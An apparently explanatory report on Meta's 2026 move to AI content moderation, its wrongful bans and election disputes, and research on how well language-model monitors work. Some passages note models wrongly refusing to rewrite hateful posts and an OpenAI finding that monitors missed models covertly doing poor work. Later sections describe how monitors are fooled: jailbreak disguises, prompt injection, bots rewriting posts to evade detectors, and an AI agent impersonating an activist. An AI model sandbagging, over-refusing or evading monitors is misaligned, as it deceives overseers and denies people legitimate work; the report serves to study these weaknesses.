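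Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta also promises that people will still make the highest-risk decisions, including the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. The promise does not mention appeals over single posts.

### Half of all reviews by June

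Three months later, in June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, as Wallace recounts in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year.

Other outlets described the goal differently. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits it to "specific content formats", which could mean videos or advertisements rather than types of violation. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios for 50%, but the headline presents a share of the workload as a share of the staff. A company could automate 90% of its easy cases and still need most of its reviewers for the hard ones.

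A review request is presumably a case that a user or an older system has already flagged, so the language models are taking over the second step, deciding whether the flag was right. Because far fewer cases reach this step, the volume of posts is a weak reason to automate it. Cost may be a stronger reason. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) says that people who spoke to the Financial Times thought Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this.

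According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. These are useful examples because people had looked at the cases twice, but the sample is unrepresentative because it leaves out everyone who never appealed. If a reviewer wrongly rejected an appeal, the model learns that mistake as the correct answer.

Meta reportedly started with Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A test of one model is weak evidence about another, even when both are given the same instructions, because they may make different mistakes.

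### What the averages leave out

Meta's main evidence for the new systems is that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. It gave these figures to the Financial Times in June. A spokesman repeated them in July, and in November the company attributed the same figures to its "latest tests". It has not said which model produced them, or whether it tested Muse Spark separately.

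In its March document, Meta says that it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a "mistake" in its counts probably means a disagreement with an expert. That standard is sensible for a rule about nudity, but less convincing for a Tamil joke about a politician if none of the experts reads Tamil.

An average can also improve even if the change made things worse for one group. The numbers in the next table are invented, but they produce exactly the improvement that Meta reports.

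| Language of the post | Share of cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the model knows well | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| Languages it knows badly | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| All posts | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The overall rate of mistakes would fall by 13%, from 10% to 8.7%, but users who write in the second group of languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. The overall rate could also fall while mistakes rose in some categories of violation, for example if the models did much better on spam, where there are many cases, and worse on political satire, where there are few. Meta has not published the figures by language or by category.

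Meta also has not said how serious the mistakes were. Wrongly hiding a holiday photo for an hour and wrongly banning a teacher permanently for child abuse each count as one mistake. If human moderators made 1,000 mistakes, including 10 permanent bans, and AI made 870, including 40 permanent bans, Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even though four times as many people had wrongly lost their accounts.

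The total number of mistakes also depends on how many cases the AI decides. If people made 100,000 mistakes in a million reviews, AI would make 87,000 in the same million. But AI review costs less, so companies use it on more cases. With about 15% more cases, the AI would make as many mistakes as the people did.

A 10% gain in violations found is similarly hard to interpret without knowing what share human reviewers found. If they found 80 of every 100 violations in the test, AI would find 88. But 88% would not be the recall for the whole site, because posts that nobody flags never reach a human or AI reviewer. In the example with 5% recall, the great majority of the hate speech would be outside the test.

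People and models also make mistakes in different ways. A tired reviewer may misjudge a slang word that a colleague would judge correctly. A model that misunderstands the word is likely to get it wrong in every post until someone corrects the model. If the same model handles the appeals, it will often repeat its error. But an engineer can fix such an error everywhere at once, which is impossible with thousands of reviewers.

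### Accused of child abuse

The best-documented complaints about Meta's automation predate the new models. In 2025, more than 500 people contacted the BBC about lost Instagram and Facebook accounts, and many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases.

"Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas, lost her account for just over two weeks. Meta did not tell her which post had broken the rules. She wondered whether its AI had mistaken her and a friend of the same age for children in a photograph of them in bikini tops. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case but gave no explanation, so it is not known whether she was right.

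A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, spent a month appealing against a ban for the same offence. The BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and said that he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. It reversed the Facebook ban two days later. If the apology was right, the moderator had made a mistake too. Moderators may hesitate to overrule an AI system that has flagged someone for child abuse, though the BBC does not report what this moderator saw.

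Meta acknowledged in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook groups, but denied a wider problem and would not comment on the individual cases. Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*, which collects press reports from that year, quotes Meta as saying that wrongful suspensions had not increased and that the number of complaints did not show over-enforcement.

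Meta is right that complaints are a poor measure of wrongful bans. More than 36,000 people had signed a petition about them, but some signers may have deserved their bans, and many people with a good case never sign anything. The total number of bans is a better guide to the scale of the problem. In July 2025 Meta said that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 99% of those removals were correct, 6,350 would still have been wrong. Few platforms would accept missing many more offending accounts to avoid such errors, but the risk of making them is a strong reason to check carefully before telling somebody that they have exploited a child.

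### Lost businesses

In July 2026, The New York Times reported on five accounts that Meta had banned. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online from Portugal with her husband. They had nearly a million followers. One night in March, Meta notified her that it had marked her accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review.

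Meta investigated the five accounts after the Times asked about them, according to 凤凰网's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article. Meta found that it had wrongly banned two, including the Hansons', and had banned one for a good reason. Hackers had taken over the other two. Meta said that all five bans came from its older AI tools, not the new ones.

One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a New York group that commemorates the end of slavery. Meta warned its leader, Athenia Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, about suspicious log-ins from Seattle and Singapore. Shortly afterwards, in 2025, Meta banned her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to regulators and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success. When potential sponsors looked up the 17-year-old organisation, they found a new account with about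 500 followers and suspected fraud.

Meta considers the bans on the two hacked accounts correct because the hackers had broken its child-safety rules. Blocking the accounts was probably necessary, but counting Rodney's case as a success means judging a ban by the activity on the account, even if the owner did nothing wrong. It is unknown whether Meta's 13% figure treats such cases as mistakes.

The Hansons' case shows another problem with counting errors. A company that estimates its error rate from successful appeals will miss every mistake it upholds on appeal. Until a newspaper asked about the case, Meta had presumably recorded both the ban and the rejection of the appeal as correct.

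It is also unclear whether a person or software rejected Hanson's appeal. Constantin calls the process automated, but Meta's March document says that people make the final decision in such cases. Either that promise did not yet apply to this appeal, or a person made the same mistake as the software.

Blaming the older tools helps Meta's case for replacing them, but the 13% figure compares the new models with human reviewers. Meta says it deploys a model only after the model has beaten the existing systems in all its tests, but it has not published a comparison with the tools that banned the Hansons.

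Meta's automated customer service also caused problems. According to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. Meta had promoted its AI support assistant in March as a way to reset passwords and get help in seconds. A weakness in the assistant can add to the moderators' work, because an intruder may post prohibited material and get the account's real owner banned, as happened to Rodney the year before.

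### A protest account that behaved like a bot

On 17 October 2026, the No Kings coalition held a day of protest across the United States and encouraged people to vote early in the midterm elections. At about 1:30 pm, at the height of the events, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The account was invisible for about 90 minutes, and the organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 pm.

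Meta first said that the account had posted, shared or commented at an unusually high rate. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports that Meta gave a different explanation a day later: a tool based on Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts, at about four times the normal rate. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said this "resembled automated bot traffic". A security system suspended the account automatically, and an automated review found the mistake about an hour later. Meta apologised for the mistake.

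If this explanation is right, the security system correctly detected automation but wrongly treated it as a threat, when a real organisation was using an AI tool to read public posts. As more people let AI tools browse for them, fast and regular reading will become weaker evidence of a hostile bot.

Nothing in Meta's explanation connects the suspension to the language models that now review posts. The system that suspended the account monitors network traffic, and it could have made the same mistake if Meta had kept every human moderator. More staff might have restored the account sooner. The automated review was quite fast compared with Hanson's appeal, but still too slow for a protest that lasted an afternoon.

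The coalition also said people had trouble finding posts about No Kings and early voting across Meta's platforms, but the explanation about the Claude tool covers only the suspended account. Meta also blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a Senate candidate in Florida that autumn.

### Lula's campaign goes to court

The most serious accusation came from the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. On 10 October the campaign told the country's electoral court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured Bolsonaro. The court gave Meta 48 hours to respond to the charge of "algorithmic selectivity", as Richter reported in *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (2026). The judge noted that only Meta controls the environment in which the events took place.

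Meta denied any bias and explained the incidents separately. The table draws on ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) and Morales' *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias* (2026).

| Incident | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|
| View counts on Instagram videos froze | A fault in more than 100 countries, which did not affect how many people saw the videos |
| Lula's advertisements stopped for an hour | A technical error |
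| Campaigns had trouble turning Instagram posts into advertisements | A worldwide fault in one tool, lasting a day |
| Meta's AI made pictures of Bolsonaro but not of Lula | A loophole involving first names and candidates' numbers, which stayed open a day longer for Bolsonaro |
| Meta restricted Lula's accounts | About 70% of the measures followed court orders |
| Meta recommended Bolsonaro's channels to users | No explanation in its statement, although the electoral court had ruled such recommendations illegal |

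These incidents involve several systems, and at least two were ordinary software faults. Meta does not attribute any of them to the new moderation models in its explanations. Observador's *Brasil no eleições. Meta afirma que aplicou medidas exigidas pela Justiça Eleitoral* (2026) also reports that the company admitted deactivating Lula's advertisements by mistake.

The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo obtained internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's, and engineers blamed system failures. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that a purely technical explanation was less plausible because the errors differed by candidate.

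One candidate can be affected by more errors than another by chance, especially when there are few errors. If ten independent faults each hit one of two candidates at random, one or the other would suffer at least seven about a third of the time. But the faults in Brazil may not have been independent, and one that stops a campaign's advertising matters more than one that freezes a counter. To test for bias, investigators would need a log of every restriction on both campaigns, with its cause, and the number of posts and advertisements each campaign had published. They would also have to exclude court-ordered restrictions.

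On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, it found Meta's response insufficient and demanded proof within 24 hours. According to Wallace, Meta listed 17 measures, including a human review within two hours whenever software restricted either presidential campaign's advertising account. Bolsonaro's campaign then said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won with 51.8% of the valid votes. In early November the court had not yet decided whether to fine Meta.

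By promising a two-hour human review, Meta in effect admits that automated decisions are not good enough for a presidential campaign in its last week. The review costs little because it covers only two campaigns, and Meta could hardly offer it to every small business that loses an account.

Lula's campaign also complained about translation. A Portuguese comment that called Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" appeared in translation as "future president", two terms that look alike in Portuguese (*presidiário* and *presidente*). The translation tool is not the moderation system, but any monitor that confused the words in the same way would misjudge which side a comment was on.

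### What employees say about the new models

The evidence against the new language models comes mainly from Meta's own employees, who spoke to newspapers anonymously. In June, some told the Financial Times that the company was introducing the models too quickly and without adequate measures of performance. According to heise, they said the models had blocked or hidden harmless posts. Meta rejected the criticism.

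*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a similar account that employees gave The Guardian in November. The employees said the AI often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and one employee who tried to raise a problem found that whole teams no longer existed. Users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Meta responded by citing its 13% and 10% figures and said users can appeal.

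Employees can see failures that outsiders cannot, and the two reports agree. But neither includes an error rate, and people who fear for their jobs or have just lost colleagues may judge the AI replacement harshly. Employees who handle complaints also see the model's mistakes every day but rarely see the posts it judged correctly.

The complaint about languages is plausible, because models usually have much less text to learn from in smaller languages. The transfer between languages that LeCun described may explain how Meta could extend its coverage so quickly, but it doesn't show that the model can recognize new insults in a language such as Sinhala. Meta's claim that the new systems understand regional code words and slang may be true on average, even if the employees are right about particular languages. Without error rates for each language, we cannot tell how many users are worse off.

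Mistakes in these languages can have severe consequences. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the advocacy group APC, argues that earlier moderation failures in poorer countries let online abuse develop into persecution offline. APC also points out that moderation there was already understaffed and slow to answer appeals. So for Sinhala, the right comparison may be between a model and two overworked reviewers, or no reviewer, and even a mediocre model could be an improvement.

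In May 2026, Meta announced it would cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse and manipulation, which makes the employees' evidence harder to interpret. If a user waits longer for a correction in November than in January, the reason could be a worse model, fewer people to fix its mistakes, or both. Wallace contrasts the current arrangement with 2018, when Facebook gathered more than two dozen experts in a "war room" before elections in Brazil and the United States. Meta still has such a centre, but software now does more of the work around it.

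A fair comparison would give the same random cases to the new models, the older tools and a properly staffed team of reviewers who read the language, and would report wrongful bans separately from wrongly hidden posts. Meta has the cases and the reviewers' past decisions, and has presumably run parts of this test already, but outsiders have seen only two averages. In October 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that Wallace cites, found that platforms had disclosed little about how their automated systems work or are tested. It called relying mainly on such systems during a fast-moving election "an untested proposition".

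## Does a more capable model make a better monitor?

Meta's switch to language models is based on the assumption, which LeCun also made, that better models are better at recognising harm. Recent tests only partly support this. On a well-defined task, a small model trained for it often does as well as the largest general models and runs faster. Extra capability helps most with unfamiliar material, such as disguised requests or new rules.

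Most of these tests compare two kinds of monitor. A trained guard is a model, usually small, trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. A general model, such as GPT-5.2, gets only a written instruction to act as a monitor.

### Large and small models on the same test

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 monitors from 17 developers. One test used 1,300 requests with a model's answers, 1,000 of which were harmful. The table shows four of the monitors with the highest recall. A number followed by B in a model's name, such as 8B, is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

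| Monitor | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per item | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Trained guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| Ministral 3B | General model | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |

Qwen3Guard's recall did not differ statistically significantly from that of the general models, but it was almost nine times as fast as GPT-5.2. Part of the speed gap is network time, because Qwen3Guard ran on the researchers' own hardware. Among monitors that ran over the internet, the trained guards were still about three times as fast.

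Waibl and colleagues left out borderline content, which made the test easier. The test also had only 300 harmless items, so a monitor that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of 1%, the rate that produced 99,900 false alarms on the imaginary platform of 10 million accounts.

General models were better than trained detectors at recognising jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, the trained detector with the highest recall, caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. It had apparently learned to detect the style of an attack rather than the user's intent. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Both would raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic, where harmless requests in this style are rare. Neither kind of monitor was reliable against every disguise, and for one type of disguise the median recall was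 only 11.6%.

Within a family of general models, the newer or larger one usually raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more jailbreaks.

| Older or smaller model → newer or larger model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 25.6% → 14.4% |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 90.5% → 86.4% | 15.9% → 12.5% |
| Ministral 3B → 14B | 74.4% → 68.3% | 29.3% → 9.7% |

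The change between the two Claude models is a clear improvement. The other two changes are harder to interpret, because a monitor that had only become more reluctant to flag anything would also show lower recall and fewer false alarms. OpenAI's gpt-oss models showed the opposite pattern. The 120B version caught more than the 20B version (88.2% against 67.3%) but also raised more false alarms.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found another exception on a mixture of about 200 items from each of seven older tests. Qwen2.5-32B missed 8.7% of the harmful items and the 7B version missed 26.1%, while their false positive rates were similar (18.6% and 15.1%). A larger model therefore sometimes reduces misses too, though Hu ran the 32B model only once and at mixed numerical precision.

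Models of about the same size differed even more. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. A version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning flagged only 16.5% of the harmless items. It missed 20.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 7.7% for the original, but its accuracy was 82% rather than 54% at the same size.

Hu also tested four trained guard models on the same items. They raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more of the harmful content outside the categories their developers had documented. For example, a guard model trained to find threats and slurs may have no category for a fake grassroots campaign.

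### What a large model costs

Platforms earn very little from each post, so the cost of checking each one matters. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of moderating messages stored with Ethereum transactions, measured cost and delay for a 1,000-byte message. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 6.6 seconds and cost $0.00445, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B took 0.9 seconds and cost $0.0000347. At those rates, checking 100 million such messages would cost $445,000 a day with Gemini and $3,470 a day with Gemma.

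Delay also affects how much harm a monitor can prevent. *CoPE* (2025) describes a 9B model that labels content according to a written policy. It explains that a slow monitor can run only after a post has appeared, when people may already have read it.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which adds delay. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning raised overall accuracy on safety tasks but could lower recall at the strict thresholds platforms need to keep false alarms rare. *RealGuard* (2026) avoids most of the delay by keeping the reasoning inside the network as numbers. Its three versions, from 1B to 8B parameters, decide in 27 to 57 milliseconds, about 13 to 16 times as fast as a comparable guard that writes its reasoning out.

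A company doesn't have to choose one model for everything, since two-stage screening sends only suspicious cases to the expensive one.

### New rules, context and neglected languages

A guard model is trained on one set of rules, so its developers have to collect new examples when the rules change, whereas a general model can simply be given the new rules. OpenAI built two open-weight models that work this way, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B and 120B, which take a policy and a piece of content and judge the content against the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for new or subtle harms, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where speed matters less.

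The larger of the two got 46.3% right on OpenAI's internal test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. Both scores are low. On ToxicChat, a public test of toxic messages, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the results as F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision P and recall R:

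F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The 20B model scored 0.799 and the 120B model 0.793, so a sixfold increase in size brought no gain. GPT-5 scored 0.810. According to the same report, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. RoBERTa, an even smaller model, did best in Grimme's comparison of classifiers on planted campaigns.

*GMP* (2026) tests moderation when the rules change and when one item contains several violations. It finds an advantage for the strongest models, with GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tending to score near the top. But some mid-sized models came close at a much lower price, and *GMP* suggests they could handle most routine traffic.

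*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that giving a model examples of past decisions had little or no benefit over good written instructions. When the researchers chose examples to suit each item, one model's time per item rose from 0.95 to 14.74 seconds.

Judging context is harder, because a post that quotes an insult to condemn it contains the same insult as a post that uses it. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem with a realistic sample of 540,000 tweets, drawn from everything posted publicly on Twitter in 24 hours in September 2022. Native speakers labelled the tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful.

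No monitor achieved both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1 caught much of the hate speech, but very few of its flags were correct. Trained classifiers could reach higher precision only by missing much more of it. Their most common mistake was to flag crude language that attacked no protected group. Even trained people agreed only moderately about what counts as hate speech, so a better model cannot remove all of the error.

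The trained classifiers were still useful for deciding what people should read first. About half the hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of all tweets with the highest scores. With a base rate of 0.29%, about one in 22 of those top tweets would be hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend that AI rank the posts and people make the decisions.

Performance was particularly poor in non-European languages. Small guard models are often unavailable for these languages, because training one can take more than a million labelled examples (*LionGuard 2*, 2025). Tonneau and colleagues found no public hate-speech classifier made for Kenya. A general model can at least attempt the task, though its fluency in a language doesn't prove that it judges content in that language well.

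People may also still be better at judging subtle material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that professional reviewers were more accurate than the models at judging whether content was suitable to appear beside advertisements, especially in complex cases. Meta reports the opposite for its newer models. Some harm may also leave few visible signs. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed cases where a model covertly did poor work.

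### Language models on both sides

These tests use fixed material, but an operator can react to a monitor. In *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024), Feng, Wan and colleagues, a team led by the University of Washington, studied what happens when both sides use language models. They used two collections of labelled Twitter accounts, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22.

In one study, language models judged whether an account was a bot from its profile, its posts and its connections to other accounts, and a majority vote combined the separate verdicts. Given only instructions and 16 examples, the models did poorly, averaging 57% accuracy for Mistral-7B and 65% for ChatGPT. Training ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts raised its accuracy by 34.7%, far more than the gain from choosing ChatGPT over Mistral.

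On TwiBot-20, the trained version reached an F1 of 0.915, against 0.891 for the best earlier detector. On TwiBot-22, it reached 0.792 against 0.726, a relative improvement of 9.1%. The earlier detectors were trained on far more data, about 8,000 accounts for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22.

Language models also helped the bots evade detection by rewriting their posts and suggesting changes to the accounts they followed. This reduced one earlier detector's F1 from 0.766 to 0.539, a drop of 29.6%. In its summary, the University of Washington rounds this to 30% and attributes it mainly to the rewritten posts, but the largest drop came from changing which accounts the bots followed.

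The summary compares the 30% drop, which is a worst case, with a 2.3% drop for the trained language models, which is an average over all the manipulations. In the trained ensemble's worst case, F1 fell by 5%, still much less than 30%. However, the bots had adapted to other detectors, not to the trained ensemble.

A later contest did target language models. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) reports that manipulation reduced the accuracy of detectors built on them by up to 48%. Such detectors are therefore not inherently hard to fool, although a defence that combined several models kept 86% accuracy under strong attacks that adapted to it.

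La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested bots that kept adjusting their behaviour. They had learned by trial and error, rewarded for spreading their message and penalised when a detector suspended them. For five days, 80 of the bots shared an experimental social network with 225 recruits, 86 of whom took an active part. The recruits reported accounts they suspected.

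Without special training, Llama 3.1 8B detected the bots with an F1 of 0.474, and the 70B version, almost nine times as large, scored 0.484. Both did worse than simply calling every account a bot, which scored 0.678 because about half the test accounts were bots. After training on accounts from the experiment, the 70B model scored 0.749, but a much simpler classifier based on account behaviour scored 0.723. A platform would have no labelled accounts on the first day of a new campaign, so it could expect results closer to the untrained scores. Combining AI verdicts with the recruits' reports worked better than using either alone.

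Attackers also benefit when models improve. *HateBench* (2025) found that hate-speech detectors performed worse on text from newer language models, which have a larger vocabulary.

### How language-model judges go wrong

Much of the evidence about biased verdicts comes from tests in which a language model chooses the better or safer of two answers. A monitor usually examines one item at a time, so the same biases may be larger or smaller in monitoring.

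One bias is a preference for the judge's own writing. On one benchmark cited in *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. A judge may also rate its own answer highly because the answer is better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with reference judgements of quality.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another source's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship from the judge is therefore a simple precaution.

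Capability alone may not be enough for monitoring ordinary text, where style can reveal the author. Ministral 3B first scored about 97% in *BELLS-O*, whose artificial examples came from another Mistral model. After an unrelated model paraphrased those examples, its score fell to 94%, while other monitors' scores barely changed. Familiarity helped the monitor catch harmful text here, but *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured answers from their own family or from models that behave similarly. A company that uses one of its models to monitor another should test whether the monitor is too lenient.

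Irrelevant wording can also sway a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of answers that were identical except for a stock phrase, irrelevant to safety, added to one of them. The correct verdict was always a tie, but one polite phrase made GPT-4 Turbo choose the altered answer almost every time. In a more realistic test, with answers from different models, the phrase changed a model's share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and the order of the two answers changed it by up to about 30. Judges that reacted to false claims of authority usually marked the answer down.

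The larger models agreed with people more often, but they were not consistently harder to sway. A jury of three models with opposing biases did better than most single judges, although the same phrase still influenced it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a text contains misinformation, instead of asking which of two texts is safer.

A text can contain instructions addressed to the model that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. General models caught at most 69.2% of these attacks in *BELLS-O*, while PIGuard, a small trained detector, caught 92.1% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. The general models were instructed to look for harm rather than injections, so better instructions might narrow the gap. This evidence supports running a small specialised detector before a general model reads the text.

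Judges also give inconsistent verdicts when they repeat a comparison. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges repeat the same comparisons ten times with deliberate randomness turned off. The judges' verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than the two Claude Sonnet judges, was the most stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini, with randomness on, had a flip rate of 56% on one reasoning question.

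Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and more than one judge. Repetition helps with close cases that the judge usually gets right. If a judge gives the right verdict on an item 70% of the time, and the runs are independent, a majority of five runs will be right 84% of the time. But on an item the judge gets wrong 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 84% of the time.

Platforms often want to send a monitor's least certain verdicts to a person, but the monitor's stated confidence can be misleading. All six general models that Hu tested were overconfident. A simple correction, fitted on labelled examples, reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction did not change any verdict or the order in which a person would review the cases.

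Verdicts can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added hints of a speaker's ethnicity, including dialect, to otherwise unchanged texts, and all four models it tested changed some of their verdicts on hate speech. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and found that they predicted people's preferences 4% less accurately when the text was in African American Language than when it was in mainstream American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes how developers' filters disproportionately remove text by or about minorities from training data. This may be one cause, because it gives models less opportunity to learn the dialect.

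Political bias is less well measured. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts without the hate. The models wrongly refused more often when the posts attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. This suggests that the target of an insult affects how a model treats the text, although a refusal is not a moderation verdict. Developers can check for such effects by changing only the dialect or the political side in a post and counting how often the verdict changes.

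### When two monitors miss the same thing

A second monitor seems an obvious remedy for the first one's mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same ones. Suppose each monitor misses a share m of harmful items, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then:

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

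If each misses 10%, independent monitors together miss only 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

| Correlation of misses | Missed by both | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The same formula applies to false alarms when a platform acts only if both monitors flag an account. In the earlier example with 10 million accounts, adding a second monitor with independent errors left 999 innocent accounts flagged and raised precision to 90%. If the monitors' errors had a correlation of 0.5, about 50,000 innocent accounts would remain flagged and precision would be 16%.

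Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two excellent monitors may therefore each miss less than two mediocre ones, but each may also be less likely to catch what the other misses.

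The 60% describes which wrong answer two models choose, so it is not a value for ρ. A monitor with only two possible verdicts has just one way to be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) is closer to monitoring, though it concerns grading by written criteria. It compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that both kinds tended to go wrong on the same items. Running one after the other brought only small gains.

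Agreement between two monitors doesn't show that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs every claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The researchers also trained a detector on the internal activity of two models to rank the claims both accept by the risk of a shared error. Probes don't necessarily avoid shared errors, since the errors of probes on different models were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. Anthropic's more encouraging result came from pairing a probe with a text classifier.

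Pairing a model with people may work better than pairing it with another model. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, the recruits agreed with the AI detectors barely more often than chance, and combining their verdicts helped. They may have disagreed partly because neither group was very accurate.

A company with a collection of known harmful items can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap. Suppose its main monitor misses 100 of 1,000 items, and it is considering two candidates for a second monitor. Candidate A also misses 100, including 55 that the main monitor missed. Candidate B misses 200, but the main monitor missed only 30 of those. B is worse on its own, but adding it would leave 30 harmful items undetected instead of 55. B is the better choice if its false positive rate is no higher than A's.

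## Who checks the monitors, and what do they cost in privacy?

Tracing an operation from one account to the next, or finding out what a monitor missed, requires someone to read what people wrote. Most of those people have done nothing wrong, and some never used the service that now stores their writing.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes one such case. People working for media outlets of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent built on Claude impersonate a real activist on Telegram. The agent read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. The network also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic had good reason to stop this, but to understand the operation, its investigators presumably had to examine records about those contacts.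 The contacts had never agreed to Anthropic's terms, and a leak of the investigators' files could have put them in danger.

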